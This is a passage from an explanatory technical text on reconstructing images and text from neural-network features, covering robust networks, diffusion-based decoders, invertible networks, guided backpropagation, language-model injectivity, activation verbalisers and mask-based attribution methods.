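With the adversarially trained network, the search produced images that resembled the target without a smoothness penalty, whichever photograph it started from. It worked for photographs from categories that were missing from the training data, and even for structured random patterns. Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the training had merely blocked small changes to the pixels, by limiting how far the search could move the image from its starting photograph. A small move was enough to get close to the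 target's features in the ordinary network, but in the adversarially trained network the features did not match closely until the permitted move was much larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training.

Adversarial training has been described as a kind of prior on the features. Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties restrict which images the search can return, whereas adversarial training changes the network so that fewer unnatural images match the target features.

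Feather and colleagues found the same effect with human observers. People recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those from ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Late metamers from every network were still harder to recognise than photographs, and Feather and colleagues note that offering only 16 options makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, since people can sometimes guess right from a badly distorted image.

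Resistance to attack doesn't seem to be what makes metamers recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31). A comparison of two modified AlexNets suggests that sampling is one of the other factors. If a program keeps only every fourth pixel of a picture with very fine stripes, the smaller picture can show broad stripes that were never there, an error known as aliasing. Engineers prevent it by blurring the picture first, a step that many classifiers leave out. Feather and colleagues added this blur to one AlexNet and compared it with another whose first stage imitates the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but metamers from the intermediate layers were much easier to recognise in the network with the blur. The blur helped little at the final layers.

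Robust features are also easier for a decoder to invert. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple decoder that mirrors the classifier's architecture. It gave better reconstructions from adversarially trained features than from standard ones, and they report that it outperformed other recent inversion methods despite being much less complex.

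Training a robust version of an ordinary classifier such as VGG-19 would give nicer reconstructions, but they would not show more clearly why the original classified a photograph as "elephant", because the robust version is a different classifier. It is usually a little less accurate, as Engstrom and colleagues mention, and it may rely on different parts of the photograph.

The task a network learns also affects how rough the reconstructions are. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* compares two image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which both turn every patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with its 768 colour values, into 768 features. The size of the layer therefore doesn't force any loss, yet the reconstructions are imperfect, and worse for SigLIP than for SigLIP2.

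The paper attributes SigLIP2's better reconstructions to its additional training tasks, such as captioning, which could plausibly make a network keep more detail than it needs for matching pictures with texts. But the training data also differed, as SigLIP learned from the English part of a large image collection and SigLIP2 from a multilingual part. One of the two encoders used to score the reconstructions was also a SigLIP2 model, which may have biased its scores towards SigLIP2, although SigLIP2 also scored higher with the other encoder, CLIP, at every image size.

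Larger images gave better reconstructions as well. The ratio of features to colour values is still one at 512 by 512 pixels, so it can't explain the improvement. Perhaps larger images help because each patch covers a smaller, simpler piece of the scene.

### Generating one plausible image

A decoder trained on squared error averages over the possible images, while a generative decoder picks one. In the two-pixel example, an ideal generative decoder would return $[1,0]$ half the time and $[0,1]$ the other half. Its output is always sharp and has the right feature, but the line is in the wrong place half the time, so its average pixel error is 1, twice that of the grey band.

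Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, built such a decoder from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. They used MiniSD, which was already trained to generate images, and left its weights unchanged. They then trained an add-on network that takes the classifier's features as input and adjusts the diffusion model's computations at several points. For ResNet50, the features are a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 channels, which the system first stretches to 32 by 32. The diffusion model also needs a text prompt, and they used the same one every time, a request for a high-quality, professional image. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors for each classifier.

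In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, reconstructions from the last grid looked like real photographs for all three classifiers: ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and the vision transformer SwinV2. For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, they came close to the originals even in colour and fine detail. For ResNet50, the layout was right, but the colours and textures matched much less well, and the picture often looked like a free interpretation of the subject.

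Neukirch and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the classifiers. They measured the similarity between the new features and the original ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. They also checked whether the class ranked first for the original photograph was still first, or at least among the top five. In a separate test, they gave MiniSD only the names of a class and a broader category it belongs to, without any features, and checked whether the classifier recognised the class.

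| Classifier | Feature similarity | From features: class ranked first / in top five | From class name only: class ranked first / in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% / 87% | 68% / 89% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% / 94% | 71% / 92% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% / 95% | 72% / 93% |

The last two columns are surprisingly close, although one measures agreement with the classifier's earlier answer and the other with the class in the prompt. But a decoder that extracted only "elephant" from ResNet50's features and then drew an arbitrary elephant could score as well as this one. High agreement on the class is therefore poor evidence that a reconstruction has recovered the particular elephant in the original image. The correct layout is better evidence, because the class name doesn't specify it.

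These reconstructions look like photographs, but their features match those of the original images only loosely. Feather and colleagues' metamers matched almost perfectly and looked like noise. The reconstructions also transfer well between networks. ResNet50 ranked the expected class first for 77% of the images rebuilt from SwinV2's features, a higher share than for those rebuilt from its own. The prior makes the reconstructions look good by steering them away from the quirks that the metamers exposed, so they don't reveal those quirks.

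A reconstruction can show that a layer contains certain information, but a rough one doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the generative decoder may have failed to use it. Neukirch and colleagues also trained versions of their decoder on pooled features, in which each channel has been averaged over the whole grid. For ResNet50, the share of reconstructions with the same top class dropped from 63% to 22%. ResNet50 computes its class scores from these same averages, so they contain everything needed to get the class right, and the decoder did not use it. In another experiment, SwinV2's features stayed the same but the small network that prepares them for the diffusion model was replaced, and the similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37.

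The gap between ResNet50 and the two newer classifiers is also hard to interpret. Neukirch and colleagues attribute it mainly to the features themselves, but the newer classifiers also take larger images, up to 384 pixels wide, and were additionally trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Updating only ResNet50's training procedure raised its similarity from 0.40 to 0.50, so part of the gap probably has little to do with the architecture.

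### Which details came from the features?

The realism of a reconstruction is weak evidence of where its details came from. Dosovitskiy and Brox gave their decoders made-up features, choosing each feature's value at random from those it takes on real photographs. The decoders for AlexNet's fully connected layers still produced somewhat realistic pictures, although there was no photograph to reconstruct. The autoencoders' decoders produced much less natural pictures. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that a decoder for AlexNet's features needs a strong image prior, presumably because those features leave out more detail that the decoder must supply.

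With a generative decoder, the natural first check is to keep the features fixed and draw several samples from different starting noise. Any detail that changes between samples did not come from the features. In the two-pixel example, the line would be on the left in some samples and on the right in others.

Neukirch and colleagues use repeated sampling for a different purpose, to find which regions of a generated image respond to one component of the features. They weaken that component, generate one image from the original features and another from the weakened ones with the same starting noise, and map where the two differ. Because the noise is identical, they attribute the difference to the change in the features. They take the median over five such pairs. The comparison doesn't reveal which other details were guesses, since both images in a pair can contain the same guess.

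Details that stay the same across all samples are harder to judge. If every sample shows green grass, either the features contain the colour or the prior makes grass green whatever the features are. One can test this by changing the detail in the photograph, recomputing the features and checking whether the reconstruction changes too. The blue apple in the last section passed this test. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* reports a similar case on a larger scale. Its decoder produced pictures with swapped colours when given the features of photographs whose red and blue channels had been swapped. A prior learned from ordinary photographs would have pulled the colours back to normal, so the swapped colours must have come from the features.

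In another experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder for HOG features, which record the directions of edges, reproduced the overall brightness of photographs very well. This was surprising because HOG normalises its values and should remove absolute brightness. They suspected that a trace of it had survived, so they multiplied all the input's pixel values by 10 or by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed. The decoder was apparently inferring brightness from the pattern of edges and the content of the scene, and it was usually right because ordinary photographs are predictable.

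Unusual pictures can also expose a prior. Neukirch and colleagues tested their ConvNeXt decoder on artworks, whose style differs from that of ImageNet photographs. The reconstructions showed the right content, but they matched the style of the originals less closely than reconstructions of photographs did.

Putting the reconstruction back through the classifier and comparing features catches only errors that change the features, such as an added object to which the layer responds. A wrong detail goes undetected if the layer is invariant to it. In the two-pixel example, $[1,0]$ has exactly the right feature even when the line was in the right-hand pixel.

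## Does what can be reconstructed show what the classifier used?

Suppose a reconstruction of the elephant photograph shows green grass, and tests confirm that the green came from the features and not from the image prior. The grass may still have played no part in producing the answer "African elephant". Similarly, the elephant's eyelashes may have played a part even if the reconstruction has lost them. An example with a two-pixel image shows why.

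### Two pixels and two mistakes

Imagine a layer that computes two features from the pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

The pixels are easy to recover from the features, because $x_1 = (f_1+f_2)/2$ and $x_2 = (f_1-f_2)/2$. For example, the image $[0.7, 0.2]$ has the features 0.9 and 0.5, and the formulas give back exactly 0.7 and 0.2.

Now let the raw score for class A be $f_1$, which is 0.9. Swapping the two pixels' values would change the reconstruction but not the score, so the score doesn't depend on which pixel is brighter, even though the layer preserves that information. Let the raw score for class B be $f_1 + f_2$, which equals $2x_1$. The second pixel has no effect on this score, yet it can be reconstructed perfectly. The reconstruction can't show that the score for class A depends on both pixels while the score for class B depends only on the first.

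A classifier can also use pixels whose values can't be reconstructed from its features. Suppose a layer's only feature is $x_1 + x_2$, and the class score equals that feature. A feature value of 0.9 could come from $[0.7, 0.2]$, $[0.45, 0.45]$ or $[0.9, 0]$, so neither pixel can be recovered. But both affect the score. For the image $[0.7, 0.2]$, setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, and setting the second to 0 lowers it to 0.7. ResNet50 similarly averages each channel over a 7-by-7 grid before computing its class scores. The location of a high value can't be recovered from the average, but every cell contributes to it.

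In this example, the sum is still recoverable, and the score depends on nothing else. More generally, anything that affects a score through a layer must leave some trace in that layer's features. But the trace may be a total or an average over many pixels, which a reconstruction can't show as a detail at one place in the picture.

### What identical features prove

One inference does hold. If the rest of the network computes the class scores from the features $\Phi(x)$ alone, the scores are some function $g(\Phi(x))$, and therefore

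$$\Phi(x) = \Phi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(x)) = g(\Phi(x'))$$

If the images $x$ and $x'$ have identical features at some layer, the differences between them can't change the prediction, whatever the later layers compute. For example, if a photograph of a red apple and a recoloured copy had the same features there, the network could not classify them differently.

Inversion is useful here because a varied set of reconstructions, like those of Mahendran and Vedaldi, reveals many changes that a layer ignores, whereas an attribution map describes a single image. Inversion can also help show that the network has lost information. If two photographs differ in the position of a dial's needle but have the same features, no later layer can recover that position.

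The inference holds only if every path from the input to the output passes through the chosen layer. Residual networks such as ResNet50 have shortcuts that carry earlier features past a group of layers, so features taken from inside such a group don't determine the scores by themselves.

The features also have to match exactly. If a later layer multiplies a feature by 100, a mismatch of 0.01 becomes a difference of 1. A search matches the features only approximately, so one has to check whether the class scores stayed the same.

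Finally, the inference applies only to the two whole images being compared, not to a detail in every image. With max-pooling over two pixels, the images $[1, 0.3]$ and $[1, 0.8]$ both give 1, so changing the second pixel from 0.3 to 0.8 has no effect. When the first pixel is 0.5, the same change raises the feature from 0.5 to 0.8. Changes to different pixels can also cancel. In the example with the sum, $[0.7, 0.2]$ and $[0.2, 0.7]$ have the same feature, although changing either pixel alone would change it.

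### The coloured apple

Dosovitskiy and Brox extended their experiment with the red, green and blue apple in a way that separates the features used to reconstruct the picture from those that decide the class. They gave the trained decoder two altered versions of each apple's 1,000 raw class scores, one with all but the five largest set to zero and one with only the five largest set to zero.

The quality of the reconstruction depended little on the five largest scores and mostly on the rest. The five largest scores are the network's top five answers, including its prediction, so most of what the decoder needed to draw the apple was in scores for classes that the network had effectively rejected. Dosovitskiy and Brox connect this with what Hinton and colleagues called "dark knowledge", the idea that the small probabilities of the wrong classes carry more information than the prediction itself.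 For example, a red apple might get slightly higher scores than a green one for several other red things, even though those scores are all far below the top score.

The comparison is uneven because 995 scores can hold more information than five. The decoder was also trained on complete sets of scores, so both altered sets differed from its training data. Still, if removing the highest score hardly changes the reconstructed picture, the picture is poor evidence of why the classifier scored that class highest.

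Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that colour can be very important for classification because changing the apple's hue changed AlexNet's predictions. The reconstructions showed only that AlexNet's features still contained information about the colour.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also found a case that resembles the second mistake. They set all non-zero features in fc6 and fc7 to a single positive value, so that only the pattern of zeros and non-zeros remained. This hardly affected the quality of the reconstructions, especially from fc6. But AlexNet computes its raw class scores as weighted sums of the fc7 features, so the scores depend on the exact values that the decoder hardly needed. Discarding the exact values may have little effect on the predicted class, because earlier research that they cite had found that two-valued features still work well for classification.

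### A classifier that keeps the whole image

Many researchers believed that a good classifier has to discard irrelevant detail as it processes an image. If so, the information left in the last layers would at least narrow down what mattered to the prediction. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) tested this belief by building a classifier that can't discard anything until its final step.

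Each block of the network splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$a' = b, \qquad b' = a + F(b)$$

where $F$ is a stack of three convolutions. To undo the step, one reads off $b = a'$ and subtracts to get $a = b' - F(a')$. The function $F$ itself doesn't need an inverse. Suppose $F$ squares its input, so that 2 and −2 both give 4. From $a=3$ and $b=2$, the block computes 2 and 7. Going back, $b$ is 2, and $a$ is $7 - 4 = 3$.

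Max-pooling would break this scheme because it discards values. To shrink the grid, Jacobsen and colleagues instead move the four values of each 2-by-2 block into four separate channels. In one of their two networks, every layer up to and including the final 7-by-7 grid therefore has 150,528 features, the same as the number of colour values in the image. The network then averages each channel over the grid and computes 1,000 class scores from the averages.

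They trained both networks on ImageNet and compared them with a standard ResNet and with RevNet, the partly reversible design they started from.

| Network | Invertible up to the final step | Share of images misclassified | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet (a) | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet (b) | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

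A network that keeps all the information in its input either needs about seven times as many weights as ResNet or is two percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues think that more engineering could narrow the gap. Network (b) reconstructed ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about 3 in a million, close to the computer's rounding error, and it recovered random noise almost as well.

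A reconstruction from the last grid of network (b) therefore shows every blade of grass in the elephant photograph, whichever class is being explained. If everything that can be reconstructed were used, the network would use every pixel of every image, even pure noise. But the final step uses only each channel's average over the grid's 49 cells, so rearranging the cells changes none of the 1,000 class scores. Because the network is invertible, each rearrangement corresponds to a different input, though probably not a natural photograph.

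Jacobsen and colleagues also estimated how much of the last grid is needed to classify images. They took 100 of the ImageNet classes, averaged each channel over the grid and kept only the directions in which the averages varied most across images. New classifiers trained on the reduced data lost significant accuracy only when fewer than about 200 directions remained. A small part of the information is therefore enough for the task, but the network's own final step could still rely on other parts.

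Features can also preserve a detail exactly while barely responding to it. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the final features respond to small changes to the image in different directions. Of the 150,528 directions, 1,000 accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and 10,000 for 97%. The explicit inverse recovers even the changes that barely affect the features, but a search that starts from noise would struggle to do so. This is another reason why a rough reconstruction doesn't prove that information is missing.

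The experiment shows that a network can classify well without losing information, but not that ordinary classifiers keep everything. VGG-19 and AlexNet, for example, lose some information in their max-pooling layers. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) reports that ordinary residual networks were invertible after training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but not after training on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. It is hard to predict whether a given network will be invertible.

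### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Researchers made the first mistake with two popular methods for producing attribution maps, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. Both methods pass a signal backwards through the network from a class score to the pixels, as when computing a gradient. The gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, and maps of it look very noisy. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce much cleaner pictures, with the animal recognisable in them.

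The ordinary gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ only in how they pass a signal back through ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero. The ordinary gradient passes the signal back if the value was positive on the forward pass. DeconvNet ignores the forward value and passes the signal back if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation passes it back only if both are positive.

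| Value on the forward pass | Signal arriving from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that the clean pictures are partial copies of the input and have little to do with the class. They began with a small network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so there is no evidence for any class to find. For one patch $y$ of the image, guided backpropagation on class $k$ returns approximately

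$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, V_{i,k})\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot y > 0\,] \;\approx\; C\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ filters and $V_{i,k}$ is the weight that connects its feature to class $k$. The bracket is 1 if the filter responded to the patch and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is a positive constant.

A two-pixel patch, $[1, 0]$, shows why the patch reappears. It activates the filters whose first weight is positive. Their second weights are positive as often as negative, so the average of these filters has a positive first weight and a second weight of about 0, which matches the patch apart from its contrast. The class affects the result only through $V_{i,k}$. The method drops the negative values of $V_{i,k}$, and the rest have the same average for every class, so the choice of class hardly changes the result. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative values, which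 cancel the positive ones on average, leaving only noise.

The approximation needs many filters relative to the size of a patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Convolution matters because it keeps the patches small. In a fully connected layer the patch is the entire image, and even with 70,000 features, a random fully connected network gave worse pictures than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

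DeconvNet produces noise on the small random network, but the image appears when a max-pooling layer is added. Pooling tends to select positions where the filter responded, so passing the signal back through those positions adds information that DeconvNet otherwise ignores. Mahendran and Vedaldi had distinguished DeconvNet from inversion because it takes extra information from intermediate layers, as had Dosovitskiy and Brox. According to Nie and colleagues, this extra information allows DeconvNet to redraw the image.

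Nie and colleagues then tested VGG-16. With random weights, both methods reproduced the fine details of a photograph of a tabby cat. Tests that randomise a network's weights build on the same idea. With trained weights, the maps lost some of the background but stayed almost the same when the researchers replaced the predicted class with others chosen at random. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps for two random classes differed much more on average for the gradient than for either of the other methods. The researchers also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, but the other two hardly changed.

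The maps from the trained network look like explanations because the background is missing, as if the method had picked out the cat. To find the cause, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later ones random. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, guided backpropagation produced practically the same map whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Those layers turn features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on their weights can't show why one class scored higher than another.

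The theory is weaker for trained networks than for random ones. Nie and colleagues argue that any two features in VGG-16's first fully connected layer produce nearly the same picture when projected back to the input, and support this by showing that the weights of two such features have similar histograms. But two lists of weights can have the same histogram with their large values in quite different positions, so the experiments are better evidence here than the derivation.

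They also go a little too far in describing the maps as unrelated to the network's decisions. The trained convolutional layers filter the image, and the class scores depend on what gets through. The maps may therefore show something about which patterns the network responds to at all, though not which ones favoured "tabby".

The comparison also doesn't prove that the gradient is a good explanation. The gradient changed greatly between classes even in the network with random weights, where it was noise, so a map can change with the class without being right.

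### The same confusion in language models

Researchers who study language models face the same problem with text instead of images. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it computes a list of features, called activations or hidden states, at each token's position. In most current models, the features at a position depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the model predicts the next token from the features at the last position.

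Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost never produce the same features at the last position, a property called injectivity. The proof treats the squared distance between the two texts' features as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's operations are analytic, a strict form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. They construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights then fall outside this set with probability one, and they show that training doesn't move the weights into it.

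This is possible because there are only finitely many texts of limited length. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each be only 0 or 1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 1 for both $[1,0]$ and $[0,1]$, but $x_1 + 1.1\,x_2$ takes the values 0, 1, 1.1 and 2.1, so a single number identifies all four inputs. Most choices of weights also work, and equal weights are a rare exception. If the inputs could be any real numbers, no such weighted sum could tell them all apart. Another paper, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), accordingly calls language models invertible only when the inputs are restricted.

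Nikolaou and colleagues compared the features of 100,000 texts, in about 5 billion pairs, and found no two texts with the same features. They also wrote a program that recovers a text token by token, trying candidates at each position until the features match. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in an average of 28 seconds per text. But the program needs the features at every position. They left for future work both efficient recovery from the last position alone and the extension of their theorem to vision transformers.

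The guarantee has limits in practice because it assumes smooth training with exact real numbers, as Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. He found no coinciding features at full precision or when he rounded the features to 8 bits, but he found a small number at 4 bits. Rounding 1 and 1.1 to whole numbers in the example above likewise makes them equal. The pairs hardest to tell apart also lay closer together, relative to how much the texts differed, when the texts were longer. In *Rep2Text* (2025), decoders that rebuilt text from the last position only recovered fragments and the general meaning, with a similarity to the original of 0.76 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

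Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when an inversion method fails, missing information is not the reason. The theorem is a weak basis for studying what causes a model's output, although they consider it a sound one. It already holds for a model with random weights, which preserves every word of a text without using any of them sensibly.

The question arises in practice with methods that describe a model's features in words. One language model, the verbaliser, receives another model's features and answers questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers reveal anything beyond the text that the other model was given. One task was to name facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, a trained verbaliser was right in 64% of cases on average. The same model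 was also right in 64% of cases when it saw only the text.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the features, and had an ordinary language model answer from the rebuilt text. This approach did as well as or better than the verbaliser at the same layer in four of the six categories of facts. The verbaliser could therefore have been recovering the text and answering from what it learned in training, much as a decoder can make grass green when the features contain no colour information.

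One experiment separated the two kinds of knowledge by training the first model on invented people with invented attributes. A verbaliser without this training answered none of the questions about them correctly. When only the verbaliser was trained on the invented people, it answered between 12% and 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the attribute. Guessing may explain part of this, as each attribute had at most ten possible values. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly questions with short factual answers.

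Later work shows that verbalisers can sometimes do more than rebuild the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three copies of a model had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three copies processed the same text, and a verbaliser made for the original model gave a different answer from each copy's features. Rebuilding the text can't explain that difference. *Activation Oracles* (2025) also tests its verbalisers on information that is absent from the text. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) still lists the possibility of rebuilding the text among the things that make verbalisers hard to evaluate.

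Features can also be reconstructed from a description that doesn't describe them well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions trained for reconstruction picked out the right set of features from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers applied directly to the features were better at sorting them into categories. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the features and whether a verbaliser can report it, so the model may still be using a concept that the verbaliser doesn't mention.

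## Can inversion produce a map of the evidence?

A reconstruction can contain details that the classifier ignores, so it does not explain a prediction by itself. Du and colleagues tried to produce an attribution map by combining the reconstruction with the original photograph and the network's later layers, which turn features into class scores. The obvious first attempt is to compare the photograph with its reconstruction, pixel by pixel.

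### Subtracting the reconstruction from the photograph

Let $x$ be the value of a pixel in the photograph and $x^*$ its value in the reconstruction. The relative difference between them is

$$s = \frac{x - x^*}{x}$$

Du and colleagues considered using $s$ as the pixel's score and rejected the idea because the map is noisy. Neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture can get very different scores.

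Suppose that two neighbouring pixels in a patch of grass have values of 0.50 and 0.52, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A deep layer does not preserve the position of each blade of grass, so the reconstruction might have values of 0.45 and 0.55 instead. The scores are then 0.10 and −0.06. Although both pixels show the same grass, one appears to be evidence for the prediction and the other evidence against it.

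Dividing by $x$ makes the problem worse in dark areas. If a nearly black pixel of 0.01 is reconstructed as 0.05, its score is −4, although the error of 0.04 is smaller than the error on the first grass pixel. At exactly 0 the score is undefined. The score also depends on where zero is placed, which is a matter of convention. Before running VGG-19, Du and colleagues subtract ImageNet's average colour from every pixel and rescale the result. The average for red is 0.485, so a red value of 0.50 becomes a number just above zero. With the same reconstruction of 0.45, its score is 3.3 instead of 0.10.

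Smoothing the map would remove some of this noise, but a large difference would still indicate what the layer lost rather than what the network used. For example, suppose a layer preserves the first of two pixels and discards the second, and the class score equals the first pixel. For the image $[0.7, 0.2]$, the reconstruction might be $[0.7, 0.5]$, where the image prior supplies the second value. The map then assigns 0 to the pixel that determines the class score and −1.5 to the pixel that cannot affect it.

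Treating small differences in the map as evidence does not work either. A plain blue sky is easy to reconstruct, partly because the prior favours smooth areas, so it would count as strong evidence for "African elephant", and equally for "zebra", because the formula does not include the class.

Subtracting one reconstruction from another works better. Neukirch and colleagues do this to map the regions that respond to one component of the features, but their maps describe the generated image, not the class score.

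### Inverting through a mask

Du and colleagues' own method, guided feature inversion, no longer lets the program paint pixels freely. The candidate image has to be a mixture of the photograph $x_0$ and a baseline $p$:

$$x_m = m \odot x_0 + (1-m) \odot p$$

Here $m$ is a mask with one value between 0 and 1 per pixel, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 keeps the photograph's pixel, 0 replaces it with the baseline's, and 0.5 mixes them equally. For the baseline, Du and colleagues considered a plain image in ImageNet's average colour, white noise and a blurred copy of the photograph, and used the blurred copy in their experiments. The choice matters because the mask can only show the effect of replacing the photograph's pixels with those of the chosen baseline.

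The program then looks for the mask that minimises

$$\|\Phi(x_m) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2 + \alpha \cdot \text{mean}(m)$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the features at pool5, VGG-19's last pooling layer. The first term is the same mismatch as in ordinary inversion. A mask of all ones reproduces the photograph and has no mismatch, so the second term charges for the area kept. The best mask keeps the places whose replacement would change the features most. The roughness of ordinary reconstructions is no longer a problem, because the visible detail comes straight from the photograph. The mask itself is now the result.

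To see what such a mask selects, suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, the baseline is 0, and the layer computes $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 0.1\,x_2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the four all-or-nothing masks score as follows.

| Pixels kept | Feature mismatch | Charge for area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| first only | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| second only | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
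| neither | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |

The best of these masks keeps only the first pixel. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it would keep both, so the result depends on the choice of $\alpha$. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object to an earlier mask method for this reason in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. That method's objective also adds quantities with no common unit, and different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them.

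The mask in this example can also drop the only pixel that a class score depends on. Suppose the raw score for some class is $10 f_2$, which equals $x_2$, the pixel that the mask dropped. Feature matching does not account for later layers, which can amplify features that contribute little to the mismatch.

Du and colleagues therefore bring in the class. They define the remainder $x_r = (1-m) \odot x_0 + m \odot p$, in which the mask's two roles are swapped, and minimise

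$$-P_c(x_m) + \lambda P_c(x_r) + \beta \cdot \text{mean}(m)$$

where $P_c$ is the score of class $c$ after softmax. The first term favours a kept part that is sufficient for the class, and the second favours one that is necessary. With $\lambda = 1$, as in their experiments, a mask that gives the kept part 0.9 for "elephant" and the remainder 0.1 contributes −0.8. A mask around one ear might give 0.6 and 0.9, which contributes +0.3 and is much worse, because the rest of the elephant is still recognisable without the ear.

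### Building the mask from channels

A mask for a 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 values. When a program can set each of them freely, it tends to find scattered specks that change the prediction without removing anything a person would recognise. Du and colleagues found that the usual smoothness penalties gave only limited improvement.

They instead build the mask as a weighted sum of the 512 channels, each 14 by 14, of conv5_4, VGG-19's last convolutional layer:

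$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{512} \omega_i A_i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0$$

Here $A_i$ is the $i$-th channel, computed once from the original photograph, and the program adjusts only the weights $\omega_i$. It then subtracts the smallest value in the sum and divides by the range, so that the mask runs from 0 to 1. Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation. The idea is that deep channels respond to meaningful parts of a scene, such as faces, and still indicate roughly where those parts are.

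Suppose that three cells show the elephant, the zebra and the grass. One channel has the values 2, 1 and 0 at these cells, and another has 0, 1 and 0. The first channel alone gives a mask of 1, 0.5 and 0, which keeps the zebra at half strength. Subtracting the second channel would remove the zebra, but the weights can't be negative. The method can only add the layer's channels together, so a clean elephant mask needs a channel that already responds to elephants and not to zebras.

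The final version also replaces the penalty on area with a penalty on the sum of the weights, to make the mask rely on few channels. This constrains the mask less than it seems to, because the program rescales the mask to the range from 0 to 1, so halving every weight halves the penalty without changing the mask. A channel that responds across the whole picture is also penalized no more than one that responds in a single cell. The final objective doesn't directly limit the highlighted area, so its size depends largely on the channels.

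### Two stages of optimisation

The program runs in two stages. At the start of the first, all 512 weights are 0.1, so the mask is the sum of the channels. Over 10 steps of gradient descent, the program reduces the mismatch at pool5 plus 10 times the sum of the weights. It resets any negative weight to zero. The first stage does not use the class, and its mask for the photograph of the elephant and the zebra highlights both animals.

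The second stage starts from these weights and takes 70 steps, halving the step size after every 10. It minimises the two class terms plus the sum of the weights. Running it once for "African elephant" and once for "zebra" turns the shared mask into two different maps. Explaining one class for one photograph takes about 8 seconds on a graphics processor with VGG-19, 6.4 with ResNet-18 and 4.8 with AlexNet.

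The objective of the second stage no longer contains the feature mismatch. Inversion only supplies the starting weights, which the second stage then adjusts using the class terms. Du and colleagues credit guided inversion with keeping artifacts out of the maps, but they report no run in which the second stage starts from equal weights. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much the 10 steps of inversion contribute to the final map, and the restriction to channels may contribute more.

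Du and colleagues tested the first stage separately, on 5,000 photographs in which people had marked the most prominent object. It did slightly better than two of six methods designed to find such objects. In one photograph with several cars, the mask mostly picked out the car in the centre. They say this car is enough for the classification, and the network's top ten predictions all relate to cars. Their claim is plausible, but they don't report what the network predicts from the masked photograph.

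### How well the maps find objects

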